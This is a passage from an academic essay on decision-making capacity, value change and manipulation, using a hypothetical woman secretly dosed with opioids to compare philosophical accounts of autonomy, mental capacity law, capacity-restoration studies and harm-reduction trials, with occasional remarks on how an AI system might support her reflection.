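John Christman responded to this kind of problem by also considering the desire's history. In his first version, from 1991, he asked whether the person resisted the process that produced the desire, or would have resisted it if they had attended to it. Mara would presumably have stopped eating the food if she had known what was in it, so her desire for opioids would not count as her own, whatever she thinks of it now. In his later work, Christman asks instead whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if they reflected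 without distortion on how it arose. Mara's present judgement matters on this version. She might learn the full story and feel that the desire is her partner's doing and has nothing to do with her. Or she might condemn what he did and still want to keep the desire, just as an adult whose parents forced her to practise the piano might love playing it.

The later version suits the strategy of restoration much better, because nobody has to know what Mara would have chosen years ago. But it is harder to apply than it sounds, because besides telling Mara her history and asking what she thinks, we need some way to check whether her reflection is distorted. Her answer doesn't settle the matter if craving, fear or a persuasive clinician is producing it.

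Other philosophers object that Frankfurt and Christman focus too much on a person's mind. On relational accounts of autonomy, relationships and circumstances matter too. Marina Oshana, for example, argues that someone whose life is under another person's control lacks autonomy even if they happily accept the arrangement. If Mara endorsed her craving but depended on her partner for food, money and every dose, Oshana would say she lacked autonomy.

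Tan and colleagues suggest that trusting relationships also make it easier for patients to reach their own decisions. In their later interviews, participants often cared less about having a free choice than about whether their parents and the staff listened to them. Some who had no real choice described the pressure as care, whereas others resented staff who belittled them or ignored their wishes. However, participants may have been coerced even if they did not feel coerced, and a skilled manipulator tries hard to earn trust.

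Substantive accounts also limit what an autonomous person can value. Natalie Stoljar argues that a preference based on an oppressive norm, such as the idea that a woman's worth depends on pleasing men, is not autonomous even if the woman endorses it after reflection. Such an account can explain what troubles us about a patient who values thinness above her life. But if an AI system used one to assess Mara, its developers would need a list of values that no free person could hold. That list might well include wanting opioids, and the system would again be deciding for her.

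### Why information and freedom from coercion are separate conditions

Reflective capacity requires that a person be informed and uncoerced. They are informed about a choice if they know the facts that could reasonably change their mind, including how they came to want what they want. They are uncoerced if nobody uses threats, or control over something they need, to deter them from an option.

Someone can be uncoerced but uninformed. Suppose a doctor offers opioid tablets to a man in pain after an operation without mentioning that they can be addictive. He is free to refuse and nobody pressures him, but he doesn't know what he is agreeing to.

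Conversely, one of the young women Tan and colleagues interviewed knew exactly what she was agreeing to when she entered treatment, but she agreed under threat. Staff had told her they would otherwise have her detained under the Mental Health Act, and she did not want that on her record. Such pressure was common in the study. Only two of the 29 participants had ever been under a formal treatment order, but 15 described having lost their freedom to choose about treatment.

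Sometimes it is unclear whether a situation is coercive. In *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, Franke, Urwyler and Prüter-Schwarte (2022) describe 17 long-term prisoners in Belgium who asked for assisted dying because they found detention unbearable. The authorities had refused to adjust the prisoners' conditions, and they later declined every request. The prisoners may have fully understood what they were asking for, and nobody had threatened them into asking. But the state controlled the conditions that made them want to die. Franke and colleagues discuss whether loss of liberty makes such a wish less voluntary.

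Opioid withdrawal creates a similar difficulty for Mara. The suffering it causes deters her from refusing the drug almost as effectively as a threat would, even though no one is threatening her. A steady and secure supply would remove much of this pressure while she thinks. But a clinic that gave her the drug only if she agreed to stop within a month would also be pressuring her, even if it wanted the best for her.

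### Ammann's criterion and the people who bind themselves

Another approach is to judge the process by which someone's values changed. Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, proposes that a change is legitimate to the degree that the person determined it themselves and could slow, stop or redirect it along the way. Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley watches more and more jazz videos because an algorithm keeps recommending them.

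All three end up loving jazz, so the difference between them can't be whether loving jazz is good. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not, even if she freely chose to attend her first meetings with the cult. Finley's is somewhere in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but the algorithm served a company's interests and may have made it harder to stop. By this standard, Mara's change was plainly illegitimate, because she didn't know it was happening and couldn't stop it.

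One objection concerns people who deliberately give up the ability to change course. A reader of Ammann's proposal compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. For example, someone with an addiction might enter a residential clinic and ask the staff not to let them leave for a month, even if they change their mind. They might be glad of this choice before and after the month, but they cannot reverse it during the month. Another reader imagined a person who expects their own values to get worse and signs an agreement restricting what their later self may do, even though the later self may strongly disagree with it.

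Ammann grants that the criterion will sometimes rule out good changes, such as pressing a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful. Ammann accepts this because the alternative is to rely on what an idealised version of a person would approve of, and it isn't clear that there is a single such version. I think we can answer the objection more directly by counting a decision to give up control as an exercise of control, provided the person made it with good information and without coercion. This would allow the month in the clinic, but not the cult's treatment of Elsa, who didn't know what it would do to her. It wouldn't justify detaining Mara for her own good, since she never agreed to give up control.

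Ammann's criterion is about how a change came about. Even if a change was illegitimate, it doesn't follow that someone should reverse it. In the 1970s some American families hired "deprogrammers" to seize adult relatives from religious groups and argue them out of their beliefs. If someone did this to Elsa, she would have no more control over the second change than over the first.

### Three difficult cases

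The accounts give different verdicts on people who are content with desires that others find alarming. The table covers Frankfurt's willing addict, a patient who reasons well but values thinness above her life, and Elsa some years later, when she is happy in the cult and depends on it for her home and friends. Verdicts under the first two accounts are about whether the person has capacity, while those under the others are about whether the desire, or the change that produced it, is the person's own.

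| Account | Willing addict | Patient who values thinness above life | Contented convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four abilities | Probably yes | Often yes | Probably yes |
| Ability to value | Yes, if he values the drug and doesn't merely crave it | Yes, unless conflict or fear prevents her from reasoning or acting | Probably yes |
| Frankfurt | Yes | Yes, if she endorses the desire | Yes |
| Christman's later version | Yes, if he accepts how the addiction began | Unclear, because starvation may distort her reflection | Unclear, because the cult may distort hers |
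| Relational | No, if someone else controls his life | Depends on the people around her | No, while the cult controls her life |
| Substantive | Depends on whether the account rules out his values | Probably no | Depends on what the cult taught her |
| Ammann | Depends on how much control he had as the addiction developed | Partly, if she chose to diet and then lost control | No |

Accounts based only on a person's present thinking tend to accept all three, provided the person is consistent. This protects people with unusual values, but also the results of successful manipulation. Rejecting any of the three requires appealing to the person's history or circumstances, or to the content of their values.

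Even without a record of Mara's old values, an AI system can tell her how her craving began and find out who controls her supply and her money. A sensible standard for her would therefore require that she has the four abilities and the ability to value, that she meets Christman's later condition, and that nobody has power over her answer. It would set no substantive limits on what she may want. This standard would let the willing addict keep his drug if he knows how he became addicted and accepts it. Some people will find that too permissive, but anyone proposing a stricter standard would have to explain why his reflection doesn't count.

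Elsa's case is harder. Suppose someone tells her about the techniques and the drugs, and she replies that she is grateful for them. This might be her considered view, or she might be repeating what the cult taught her to say to outsiders. A helper could offer her somewhere else to live for a while and ask again, without trying to talk her out of anything. If she returned to the cult after that, the helper would have much less reason to doubt her answer, but still couldn't be certain of it.

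### Lost capacity and overwritten values

Restoration applies only if Mara has lost the capacity to reflect. The opioids may have left her too drowsy to follow an explanation, or withdrawal may make her so desperate that she can't consider more than one option. In either case, clinicians can stabilise her and repeat the interview later, since many psychiatric patients regain capacity with treatment.

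Alternatively, the years of dosing may have changed what she cares about but left her reasoning intact, which is value overwriting. After several stable weeks, she describes the risks accurately, compares the alternatives, knows what her partner did and has a supply that nobody can use against her, and she still prefers opioids. Restoration is then complete, and any further pressure from the AI system would be an attempt to change her values.

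In the first week, Mara might say the same thing whether she has lost capacity or had her values overwritten. Repeating the MacCAT-T would help to distinguish the two cases, because lost capacity should produce low scores that rise as she recovers, while overwritten values might not lower her scores.

The two kinds of damage can also occur together or look alike. Harcarik and colleagues describe a severely depressed patient who seems indifferent to living or dying. They acknowledge that it can be very difficult to tell whether the patient has no relevant values left or still has them but can't reach them. If Mara's old values are only out of reach, some may return as she recovers, even though nobody knew what to look for.

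A manipulator may also damage the ability to reflect by changing someone's values. If the cult taught Elsa that doubt is a betrayal, she might score well on any interview about medical treatment and yet be unable to question her love of jazz without panic. She would then have the capacity to decide about treatment but not about whether to keep valuing jazz, which matters most to the cult.

Restoring a person's ability to think may also change their values. Many of the patients Tan and colleagues interviewed had refused food when they were very ill and were later glad that someone had overruled them. Regaining weight may have helped them think clearly, changed what they cared about, or both. Stabilising Mara could likewise change what she wants before she has begun to reflect, so the AI system should tell her this beforehand, as far as she can follow it, and ask her again afterwards.

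## How psychiatry restores decision-making capacity

Psychiatrists often treat people who can't currently make a decision about their treatment, hoping they will be able to make the next one. *Get Well Enough to Make the Right Decision for Themselves* (Law, Stergiopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiences of clinicians who work with such patients and of the people who make decisions on the patients' behalf. The title states the aim, though a patient who gets well enough to decide may still make a decision her doctors think is wrong. If an AI system is to do something similar for Mara, it matters how often treatment restores the capacity to decide and what patients think of the treatment afterwards.

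### Recovering from an illness and recovering a life

Clinical recovery means a person's symptoms lessen and they function better, for example by returning to work. Personal recovery means they build a life they find worthwhile, whether or not the symptoms go away. A man who still hears voices but has good friends and a job he likes may have recovered personally but not clinically. It is also possible to lose all one's symptoms and still spend one's days alone, seeing no point in anything.

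In 1993 William Anthony, an American researcher on psychiatric rehabilitation, described personal recovery as a process in which people change their attitudes, values and goals, and find a satisfying life despite the limits an illness imposes. His description became the best known. In 2011 Mary Leamy and colleagues reviewed published accounts of personal recovery and grouped the main themes into a framework called CHIME, for connectedness, hope, identity, meaning in life and empowerment.

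Anthony's description fits Mara's case in one respect. He expected people's values to change, so she could recover without becoming her former self, and nobody would need a record of her former values. But the idea of personal recovery does little to show whether a manipulator caused the change. Elsa, who joined the jazz cult, has friends, hope, a strong identity and a sense of purpose. Of the five CHIME themes, only empowerment gives much reason to worry about her.

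Clinicians who aim at personal recovery treat patients as experts on their own lives and distrust professional judgments that a patient lacks capacity. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions* (Vincens Pons, Salvador‐Carulla et al., 2020) cites research in which people with schizophrenia felt that caregivers considered them incapable, but believed that being trusted would help them cope. Capacity restoration begins with such a judgment. If a clinician declares that Mara can't decide about opioids yet, another person gains authority over her soon after she has escaped her partner's control. But a helper who took her at her word during withdrawal would have no reason to ask her again after it passed.

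Vincens Pons and colleagues suggest that clinicians should assess capacity mainly to find out what support a person needs, rather than to sort people into capable and incapable. This removes much of the conflict. Some remains when a patient who has had all the support anyone can think of still can't follow the explanation and refuses treatment, because someone then has to decide whether the refusal is valid.

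### Support the decision, wait if possible, and only then decide

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, clinicians must presume that Mara has capacity unless they can show otherwise, and an unwise choice isn't enough to show that she lacks it. They must also take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding that she can't.

Supported decision-making means helping someone make their own decision instead of making it for them. A clinician might use plainer words, see Mara at the time of day when she is most alert, or invite a friend she trusts. Repetition can help too. In one small study that Vincens Pons and colleagues reviewed, people with psychosis understood more after hearing the information several times.

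But extra information can also reduce a person's capacity to decide. *Effects of group metacognitive training (MCT) on mental capacity and functioning* (Naughton, Nulty et al., 2012) cites earlier work with patients at a secure hospital in Dublin who had apparently consented to a research assessment. A quarter of them were unable to make a treatment decision, and this rose to 37.5% when researchers gave them extra information. Mara needs to know what her partner did, how it affected her and what she could do now. Telling her all of it in one afternoon could leave her less able to decide, so the AI system should spread it over several conversations.

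If support fails, whoever would decide for Mara must consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when. Someone may have to respond to an overdose tonight, but many decisions can wait, such as whether she should spend the next year on a prescribed substitute.

When a decision can't wait, the Act requires someone to make it in the person's best interests. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes, and the beliefs and values that would probably influence them if they had capacity. So at this last step the decision-maker needs something like a value baseline, which Mara lacks.

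Ireland follows a similar order under its Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, but provides more formal kinds of support. An assistant can help a person obtain and understand information, a co-decision-maker can decide jointly with them, and a court can appoint a representative if neither is enough. Anyone who intervenes must consider how likely the person is to recover capacity and whether the matter can wait until then.

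The reform has been slow. The Act took full effect in April 2023 and gave the courts three years to review every adult ward of court (a person whose affairs a court had taken over). Mondaq's *Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that an amendment of March 2026 allows extensions in individual cases, to 25 October 2027 at the latest. Some wards could therefore still be waiting for a decision about their capacity almost 12 years after the Act was passed.

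### Mental health law and its gaps

Both countries' mental health laws also let doctors detain people because of a mental disorder and the need or risk it creates, even if they have capacity. England and Wales are reforming theirs through the Mental Health Act 2025, which became law on 18 December 2025, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026). NHS Providers' *The Mental Health Act 2025* (2026) says it will take eight to ten years to phase in, and Rethink Mental Illness' *The Mental Health Act 2025* says the main changes are expected in 2027 at the earliest. *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025* lists the few provisions that took effect in February 2026, which mostly concern tribunals, conditional discharge and transfers from prison.

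Irwin Mitchell's *What should we look out for with the new Mental Health Act* explains that people use advance choice documents to record their wishes about future treatment in case they become unwell and lose the capacity to express them. One of the changes still to come will require health bodies to consider the particular benefits of writing one within a year of leaving hospital, when people can still remember what the illness and the treatment were like. Once Mara can reflect, she could write one in case she loses capacity again.

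Even a clear advance directive may not determine whether a patient is treated. In July 2026, the Irish High Court ruled invalid a mentally ill woman's directive that opposed psychiatric treatment even if her life was at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Mentally ill woman’s advanced healthcare directive ruled invalid by High Court* (2026).

Ireland has been replacing its mental health law too. Kelly (2024), in *Ireland’s Mental Health Bill 2024*, describes a bill that would have clinicians presume capacity and let patients consult people they choose before anyone concludes that they can't decide. Kelly, a psychiatrist, approves of much of the bill but objects to relying on the 2015 Act for involuntary patients who lack capacity and refuse care, because that Act was not designed for them; a system of support works best for people who will accept it. Ireland enacted the new law in May 2026,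 according to *Ireland Bans Electroshock Treatment on Minors* (2026), a press release from Citizens Commission on Human Rights International, which campaigns against psychiatric practices. The final text may differ from the bill Kelly reviewed.

Doctors could not detain Mara for opioid dependence alone. The Irish bill prohibits involuntary admission on the sole ground of drug addiction, and English law does not count drug dependence as a mental disorder.

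Capacity law also fits coercion badly. The Mental Capacity Act covers people who can't decide because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, so it can miss someone who reasons well but is too frightened of a partner to say what they want. The English High Court has kept an older power to protect such people, which the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2012 in a case about an elderly couple whose son was allegedly controlling them. Judges have said this power is mainly meant to give people room to decide for themselves, free of pressure, rather than to decide for them. Restoration would do something similar for Mara in her first week.

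### The UN committee's objection to capacity tests

The United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006. In 2014 the committee that monitors it published an interpretation of the right to equal recognition before the law, rejecting capacity tests as a reason for taking decisions away from disabled people. The committee argued that authorities apply these tests in a discriminatory way. It also objected that the tests are based on the assumption that an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of someone's mind, and that authorities then deny a basic right to anyone who fails.

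The committee wants countries to replace substitute decision-making with support. If supporters can't find out what a person wants despite serious efforts, they should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not on what others think is best.

Mara says plainly what she wants, so the committee would presumably want her helpers to respect it whatever she scores on a capacity interview. But the committee also requires safeguards against undue influence, and it counts fear, threats, deception and manipulation between a person and their supporter as signs of such influence. Her partner's behavior would meet that description if he were still in the house. Now that he has gone, these signs offer less guidance, because his influence persists in what she wants and there is no longer a relationship to examine.

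Defenders of capacity tests reply that the tests protect patients. If doctors may force treatment on someone because of a diagnosis alone, that person can't avoid it by showing that they can decide for themselves. *Increased autonomy with capacity-based mental health legislation in Norway* (Wergeland, Fause and colleagues, 2022) describes the argument that mental health law discriminates when it allows coercion without requiring a lack of capacity, because it then assumes that people with severe mental illness can't consent.

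Some people who might face coercion also accept it. Kelly quotes a study by Gergel and colleagues in which most of the UK service users who responded endorsed involuntary treatment for people with impaired decision-making abilities. This weakens the claim that such treatment always violates patients' rights as patients understand them, although a majority can't consent for the others. Not all governments have accepted the committee's view either. In August 2026 Ireland told the committee that it would keep substitute decision-making where "necessary", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026).

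Ireland's 2015 Act seems to partly answer the committee's complaint about discrimination. It tests only whether a person can make the decision and doesn't require an impairment of the mind or brain, so in principle it treats everyone alike. But assessors will still test people with a diagnosis far more often than others who reason just as badly.

The complaint about accuracy is harder to answer. Clinicians agree closely when they score the same interview, but they could all be making the same mistake. This might happen when they judge *insight*, their word for a patient's recognition that they are ill and need treatment. *Insight Under Scrutiny in the Court of Protection*, a survey of English judgments, notes that the word appears in neither the Mental Capacity Act nor the Mental Health Act 1983, yet insight plays an important role when the court considers someone's capacity. If Mara denied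 that her opioid use was a problem, an assessor might take the disagreement itself as evidence that she couldn't decide.

Both sides of the dispute would start by supporting Mara and keeping away anyone who threatens or deceives her. If she were still too desperate after this to consider more than one option, defenders of capacity tests would let someone else make an urgent decision for her, but the committee would not.

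### How many patients regain capacity

*Retrospective views of psychiatric in-patients regaining mental capacity* (Owen, David and colleagues, 2009) followed people admitted to three wards of the Maudsley Hospital in London in 2006 and 2007. Of 350 consecutive admissions, the researchers interviewed 200 and found that 115 lacked the capacity to make the main decision about their treatment, which was usually whether to take medication or stay in hospital. A researcher judged each patient's capacity using the MacCAT-T, the patient's notes and a clinical interview.

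The researchers interviewed 94 of the 115 patients again about a month later, or at discharge if that came sooner. Of these, 35 (37%) had regained the capacity to decide.

In the original paper, 83% of the 35 patients who had regained capacity approved of what psychiatrists had decided for them. A later review by Vincens Pons and colleagues mistakenly reports that 83% of all the patients who lacked capacity at admission had regained it after a month and could approve of those decisions, which gives a much more hopeful impression.

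Recovery also depended on the illness. Owen, Chis Ster and colleagues (2010), in *Regaining mental capacity for treatment decisions following psychiatric admission*, analysed the same 115 patients by diagnosis. The odds of *not* regaining capacity within a month were about 3.6 times as high for schizophrenia and related disorders as for mania, and about 5.4 times as high as for depression. The sample was small, so these ratios are very uncertain. The first could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 11.6. The study also found some evidence that improved insight was a poorer sign of regained capacity in depression than in the other two illnesses, which is another reason not to use agreement with a diagnosis as the test of capacity.

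Patients do better over longer periods. Vincens Pons and colleagues report an Irish study by Fernandez and colleagues of 56 involuntarily admitted people with psychosis. At admission, 37.5% (21 people) lacked capacity. That fell to 17.9% after six weeks and 5.4% (3 people) after twelve.

Dornan, Kennedy and colleagues (2015) interviewed 37 patients twice at the secure hospital in Dublin, typically about six months apart (*Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*). Psychiatrists judged nine patients unable to make a treatment choice at the first interview and two at the second. (The paper's summary gives a fall from 35% to 8%, but these figures also include patients who were unfit to plead in court.) The seven patients on clozapine, which doctors often reserve for psychosis that hasn't responded to other medication, improved more than the other 30. But patients weren't randomly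 assigned to clozapine and there was no untreated group, so the study can't separate the effects of medication, time and having taken the test before.

These figures suggest that a month is often too soon to conclude that someone won't recover. They can't be used to predict how long Mara would take to recover, because most of the patients had psychosis, while she has been taking opioids for years. The researchers also didn't record what patients cared about before falling ill, so those who regained capacity might have returned to their old values or ended up with quite different ones.

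### Can someone train the ability to decide?

Psychiatry has ways to restore capacity besides time and medication. Naughton and colleagues tested metacognitive training, a course that teaches people with psychosis to notice habits such as jumping to conclusions and being too confident in faulty memories. Instructors show how these habits mislead everyone, and the group then practises catching them. The researchers offered the course, which ran for 16 sessions over eight weeks, to eleven men at the Dublin hospital and compared them with eight men on the waiting list.

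After the researchers adjusted for starting scores, the men who took the course improved more on the MacCAT-T than those who waited (p = 0.019). Men who attended more sessions also gained more, mainly in understanding and reasoning. Symptom scores showed no corresponding change. If this result holds up, people can get better at making decisions without much clinical recovery.

That is far from certain, because places on the course went to the first men to come forward rather than at random, and the interviewer sometimes knew who had taken it. The men who waited also had worse histories of substance misuse. Naughton and colleagues reasonably argue that a randomised trial would be hard to justify in a hospital where many patients can't consent to one, but that doesn't make the evidence stronger.

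The approach is still attractive for Mara because it teaches people to question their conclusions without telling them what to conclude. An AI system could help her notice, for example, that she always remembers how the drug relieves her and rarely remembers the hours before the next dose. But the men in Dublin practised judging facts and were then tested on a choice between two antipsychotic drugs and no medication. The study doesn't show whether such training makes people better at examining what they want from life.

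### What patients say later about being overruled

Retrospective endorsement is a person's later approval of an intervention they did not accept at the time. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called the hope for such approval the "thank you" theory of paternalistic intervention. We need to know how common this approval is before we ask whether it justifies the intervention.

Owen and colleagues asked patients at the second interview whether the right decisions had been made on their behalf. Among those who had regained capacity, 29 of 35 (83%) said yes. Of the 49 who had not regained capacity but could answer, 20 (41%) said yes. Across both groups, 58% of those who answered said yes.

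Of 21 patients who regained capacity after doctors had detained them against their will, 19 agreed that doctors had decided for them when they needed it. Four agreed that doctors had made decisions the patients wished they hadn't. Owen and colleagues remark that the patients may not have liked being admitted much, and that people can approve of a decision without being grateful for it.

The gap between 83% and 41% is some evidence that approval comes with a recovered ability to decide, since both groups had spent about a month in treatment. But the patients who regained capacity may have been those the treatment helped most. Patients might also have said what they thought would get them home sooner, although the researchers stressed their own independence from the ward staff.

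Patients who agree with their doctors may be more likely to count as having regained capacity, because appreciation includes accepting that treatment might help. They are also more likely to approve of what the doctors did. Owen and colleagues assessed capacity before asking for opinions, so the opinions didn't influence the assessments, but agreement with the doctors could still affect both. An assessor should be able to pass a patient who understands why others think treatment would help and has an intelligible reason for disagreeing.

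A much larger study measured whether patients approved of their admission, but not their capacity. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) used data on 2,030 involuntary patients in ten European countries. Three months after admission, researchers asked them to rate the admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). Of the 1,353 who gave a rating, 847 (62.6%) chose a number above 5, which counted as approval.

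A third of the patients never gave a rating. The approval rate would have been 42% if all of them had disapproved and 75% if all had approved. Neither extreme is likely, but patients who resented their treatment may well have been harder to find. Many eligible patients had also declined to join the study.

Approval was lower among patients forced to take medication (57.7%) than among the rest (64.6%). The difference remained after McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted for symptoms at admission, diagnosis, sex and country. Forced medication may not have caused the disapproval, because the patients who fought hardest against medication might have disapproved anyway. Seclusion and physical restraint had no clear association with approval, but seclusion was much rarer, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

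People's answers also seem to depend on what they are asked and when. Owen and colleagues mention another UK study in which only 40% of patients thought, a year later, that their involuntary admission had been justified. Nobody tested whether they had capacity when they answered. These studies can't show whether approval fades with time, because they asked different people different questions.

None of this shows whether treatment restored patients' values or changed them. Suppose a man refuses medication because he cares more about his religious visions than about his health. After a month of treatment he no longer has visions, cares about his health again, and says the doctors were right. The medication may have restored his earlier values, or it may have turned him into someone who approves of medication. His approval is consistent with both explanations, just as Elsa's gratitude to the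 cult is.

### What changed when Norway adopted a capacity test

Since 1 September 2017, Norway has allowed compulsory psychiatric treatment only for patients who lack the capacity to consent, unless they endanger their own life or the life or health of others. Assessors evaluate much the same four abilities as the MacArthur model. If there is doubt about whether a patient understands what consent entails, the patient may refuse the recommended treatment and is still entitled to other necessary care. Sceptics feared that very ill people would avoid treatment and that they and their families would suffer as a result.

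Wergeland and colleagues interviewed twelve people who had been under community treatment orders, which require patients living outside hospital to accept treatment. Clinicians had judged them capable of consenting and lifted the orders around the time the law changed. More than two years later, almost all were receiving the same care as before, and two were back under an order. Many said that staff now listened to them more and that they felt freer to disagree.

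Twelve interviews can't show whether the sceptics were right, partly because eighteen of the people invited declined, and some of them may have fared worse. The interviews are more informative about what the change was like. Several participants didn't understand how doctors could have treated them by force for years and then stopped, although their health hadn't changed. One woman, whom the researchers call Klara, was angry at first because she feared losing her care, and she asked what the point of all those years had been.

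In September 2017, Norway changed the standard that decided whether Klara's refusal counted. She had not suddenly regained capacity. A person's freedom can therefore depend on where someone else sets the capacity baseline.

It is also unclear why almost everyone kept the same treatment. They may have valued it all along and objected only to the compulsion. But some participants still felt passive after years of coercion, and several found it hard to make decisions about their own care. Such a person might keep a treatment because they want it or because they have stopped imagining anything else. Mara has also spent years under another person's control, and she may need practice in making choices as well as the ability to make them. The AI system could start by asking her to make small choices, such as which clinic to visit or who should come with her, and leave the decision about opioids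 until she is used to being asked.

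## What harm reduction does for people who use drugs

Mara will still depend on opioids while she gets used to making small choices. She could overdose in that time, or turn to a dealer if her supply ran out. Harm reduction tries to prevent such outcomes without requiring anyone to stop taking drugs. *An ethical defense of safer supply* (Krieger, 2026) compares harm reduction with what people would otherwise do, which is mostly buy and use street drugs.

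Needle exchanges give people clean needles, and supervised injection sites give them somewhere to inject where staff can respond to an overdose. Outreach workers hand out naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. Doctors prescribe methadone or buprenorphine, long-acting opioids that prevent withdrawal. In a few countries they also prescribe the drug a person is addicted to, which Krieger calls safer supply. Housing First programmes give homeless people a flat without first requiring them to give up drugs or start treatment. When researchers tested this in five Canadian cities, it kept people housed much more reliably than the usual services did, but didn't clearly reduce their drug use.

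None of these services requires abstinence. A man can collect clean needles every week for ten years without ever saying he wants to stop. Staff may ask whether he wants treatment, but he gets the needles whatever he answers. Krieger points out that ordinary medicine works the same way. If a patient with high cholesterol struggles to change her diet, her doctor should still prescribe statins.

### Safer use and a restored capacity to reflect

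Harm reduction leaves people's present aims alone. Capacity restoration also lets people keep their aims, but it first tries to restore their ability to question those aims.

Suppose a woman injects safely at a clinic for twenty years and never considers whether she wants to keep injecting. Harm reduction has succeeded, because she is alive and free of HIV, but nobody has restored her capacity to reflect. Now suppose a man learns how he came to depend on heroin, thinks it over clearly and goes back to buying it on the street. He has regained his capacity to reflect, but he is as likely to overdose as before.

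Harm reduction keeps restoration possible by preventing deaths. It can also prevent serious infections and prison sentences, which limit what people can choose later. Someone who no longer spends the day looking for money and drugs may also have more time to think about what they want. This last benefit is plausible, but researchers would need to measure it, because a programme can prevent overdoses without making anyone more reflective.

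### Heroin clinics in Switzerland and Canada

In supervised heroin treatment, patients inject pharmaceutical heroin at a clinic while staff watch. Switzerland introduced it in the 1990s for people whom other treatments had not helped. In a randomised trial in Geneva, published in 1998, Thomas Perneger and colleagues recruited 51 people who had failed in at least two treatments. They offered 27 of them heroin immediately. The other 24 had to wait six months and could have any conventional treatment in the meantime, usually methadone.

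Six months later, 25 of the 27 were still in the heroin programme. One person in that group used street heroin every day, compared with ten in the waiting group. The heroin group's mental health and social functioning also improved more, but their work, housing and use of other drugs did not.

The North American Opiate Medication Initiative (NAOMI) ran a larger trial in Vancouver and Montreal from 2005 to 2008. Its 251 participants had been dependent on opioids for at least five years, injected daily and had tried at least two treatments. The researchers randomly assigned 111 of them to oral methadone, 115 to injectable heroin and 25 to injectable hydromorphone, a similar opioid. *Client satisfaction among participants in a randomized trial* explains that the hydromorphone group let the researchers use urine tests to check whether people were telling the truth about using street heroin. Neither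 participants nor staff knew which of the two injectable drugs a person was getting. *Yet they failed to do so* reports that the participants on hydromorphone could not tell it from heroin. People in both injection groups could inject up to three times a day for twelve months. *A chance to stop and breathe* adds that all participants saw a doctor at least monthly and could get other care on site.

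In the main results, published in 2009, 87.8% of the heroin group were in some form of addiction treatment or had stopped using after a year, compared with 54.1% of the methadone group. Street heroin use fell from 26.6 days a month to 5.3 in the heroin group and from 27.4 to 12.0 in the methadone group. The injections also carried risks. Ten patients overdosed and six had seizures, so it mattered that staff were there to treat them.

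These are large differences, but the participants knew whether they were getting an injection or methadone. Some may have joined hoping for heroin and left when they were assigned methadone, which would exaggerate heroin's advantage in keeping people in treatment. Most had also done badly on methadone before. The trial gives good reason to offer heroin to people like them, but very little reason to offer it to Mara before she has tried another treatment.

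Results from ordinary clinics and larger programmes are broadly similar. *Substitution treatment for opioid addicts in Germany* reports that a trial with 1,032 patients in seven German cities kept 67% of its heroin group in treatment for twelve months. A follow-up of 1,969 Swiss patients, published in 2001, found that more than 70% stayed in treatment for over a year.

None of these studies measured decision-making capacity as an outcome. Charland (2020) complains in *A Puzzling Anomaly* that researchers had never properly tested the capacity of people in heroin trials with an instrument such as the MacCAT-T. We therefore don't know whether a year of steady supply made participants better at weighing a decision.

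There is slightly more evidence about changed goals. Swiss patients who stayed longer were more likely to start a treatment aimed at abstinence. Stability may have given them time to reconsider, or the people who stayed may have been more determined from the beginning. In Canada, *Differential long-term outcomes for voluntary and involuntary transition* followed 139 NAOMI participants who had received injections. Sixteen chose to move to oral treatment, 95 moved because they had to and 28 dropped out. The goals of the sixteen may have changed, or they may just have been tired of travelling to a clinic three times a day.

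Most of the 95 had to move because the trial was over. *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy* criticises the ethics boards for approving a plan that returned people who had repeatedly failed on methadone to methadone or similar treatments, even if heroin had worked well for them. After three months of transition, the trial offered no further treatment or support. The treatment had given participants a year in which they could make plans, but they couldn't rely on it continuing.

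### How craving changes the price of a dose

Even with a steady supply, a person's desire for the drug rises and falls between doses. Gary Badger, George Loewenstein and colleagues measured how much this matters in 13 people who had given up heroin and were taking buprenorphine on a fixed schedule (Jarrett, 2007, *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*).

Over eight weeks, the researchers repeatedly gave participants a real choice between money and an extra dose of buprenorphine, which they would receive in five days, when their next regular dose would be overdue. Participants sometimes chose just before a regular dose, when they were craving it, and sometimes just after one.

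Participants valued the extra dose at a median of $60 when they were craving and $35 when they weren't. In a separate part of the study, craving participants valued an extra dose at $75 if they could have it immediately.

Participants' present craving changed the price by $25, even though the dose in five days' time and the state in which they would receive it were the same in both cases. With only 13 people, the exact amounts mean little, but the pattern fits earlier research on hunger and thirst.

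The researchers concluded that participants who had just had a dose, and answered $35, underestimated how badly they would want another in five days. Those who were craving had a better idea of what it would be like, but they may have overestimated how much the craving should matter compared with everything else they could do with the money.

An AI system should therefore ask Mara what she wants both before and after a dose, rather than assume that she speaks for herself only in the hour after one. In that hour, she may agree to stop by Friday because Friday's craving seems remote, but just before a dose she may be unable to imagine any Friday without one. The system should write down both answers and show them to her. She could then take into account that her wishes change over the day, which she might never have noticed while her partner was secretly controlling the doses.

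### Whether people addicted to heroin can consent to receiving it

A doctor needs Mara's consent before giving her opioids. Philosophers disagree about whether someone addicted to heroin can validly consent to a trial or treatment that provides it, even if they are neither intoxicated nor in withdrawal when they agree. Charland first raised the doubt in 2002. His argument is roughly this:

1. People can validly consent only if they have decision-making capacity, which includes being able to weigh risks and benefits.
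2. Severe addiction compels people to seek and use the drug. It also often leaves them without stable values by which to weigh anything against it.
3. They may therefore be unable to weigh an offer of the drug itself, even while sober.
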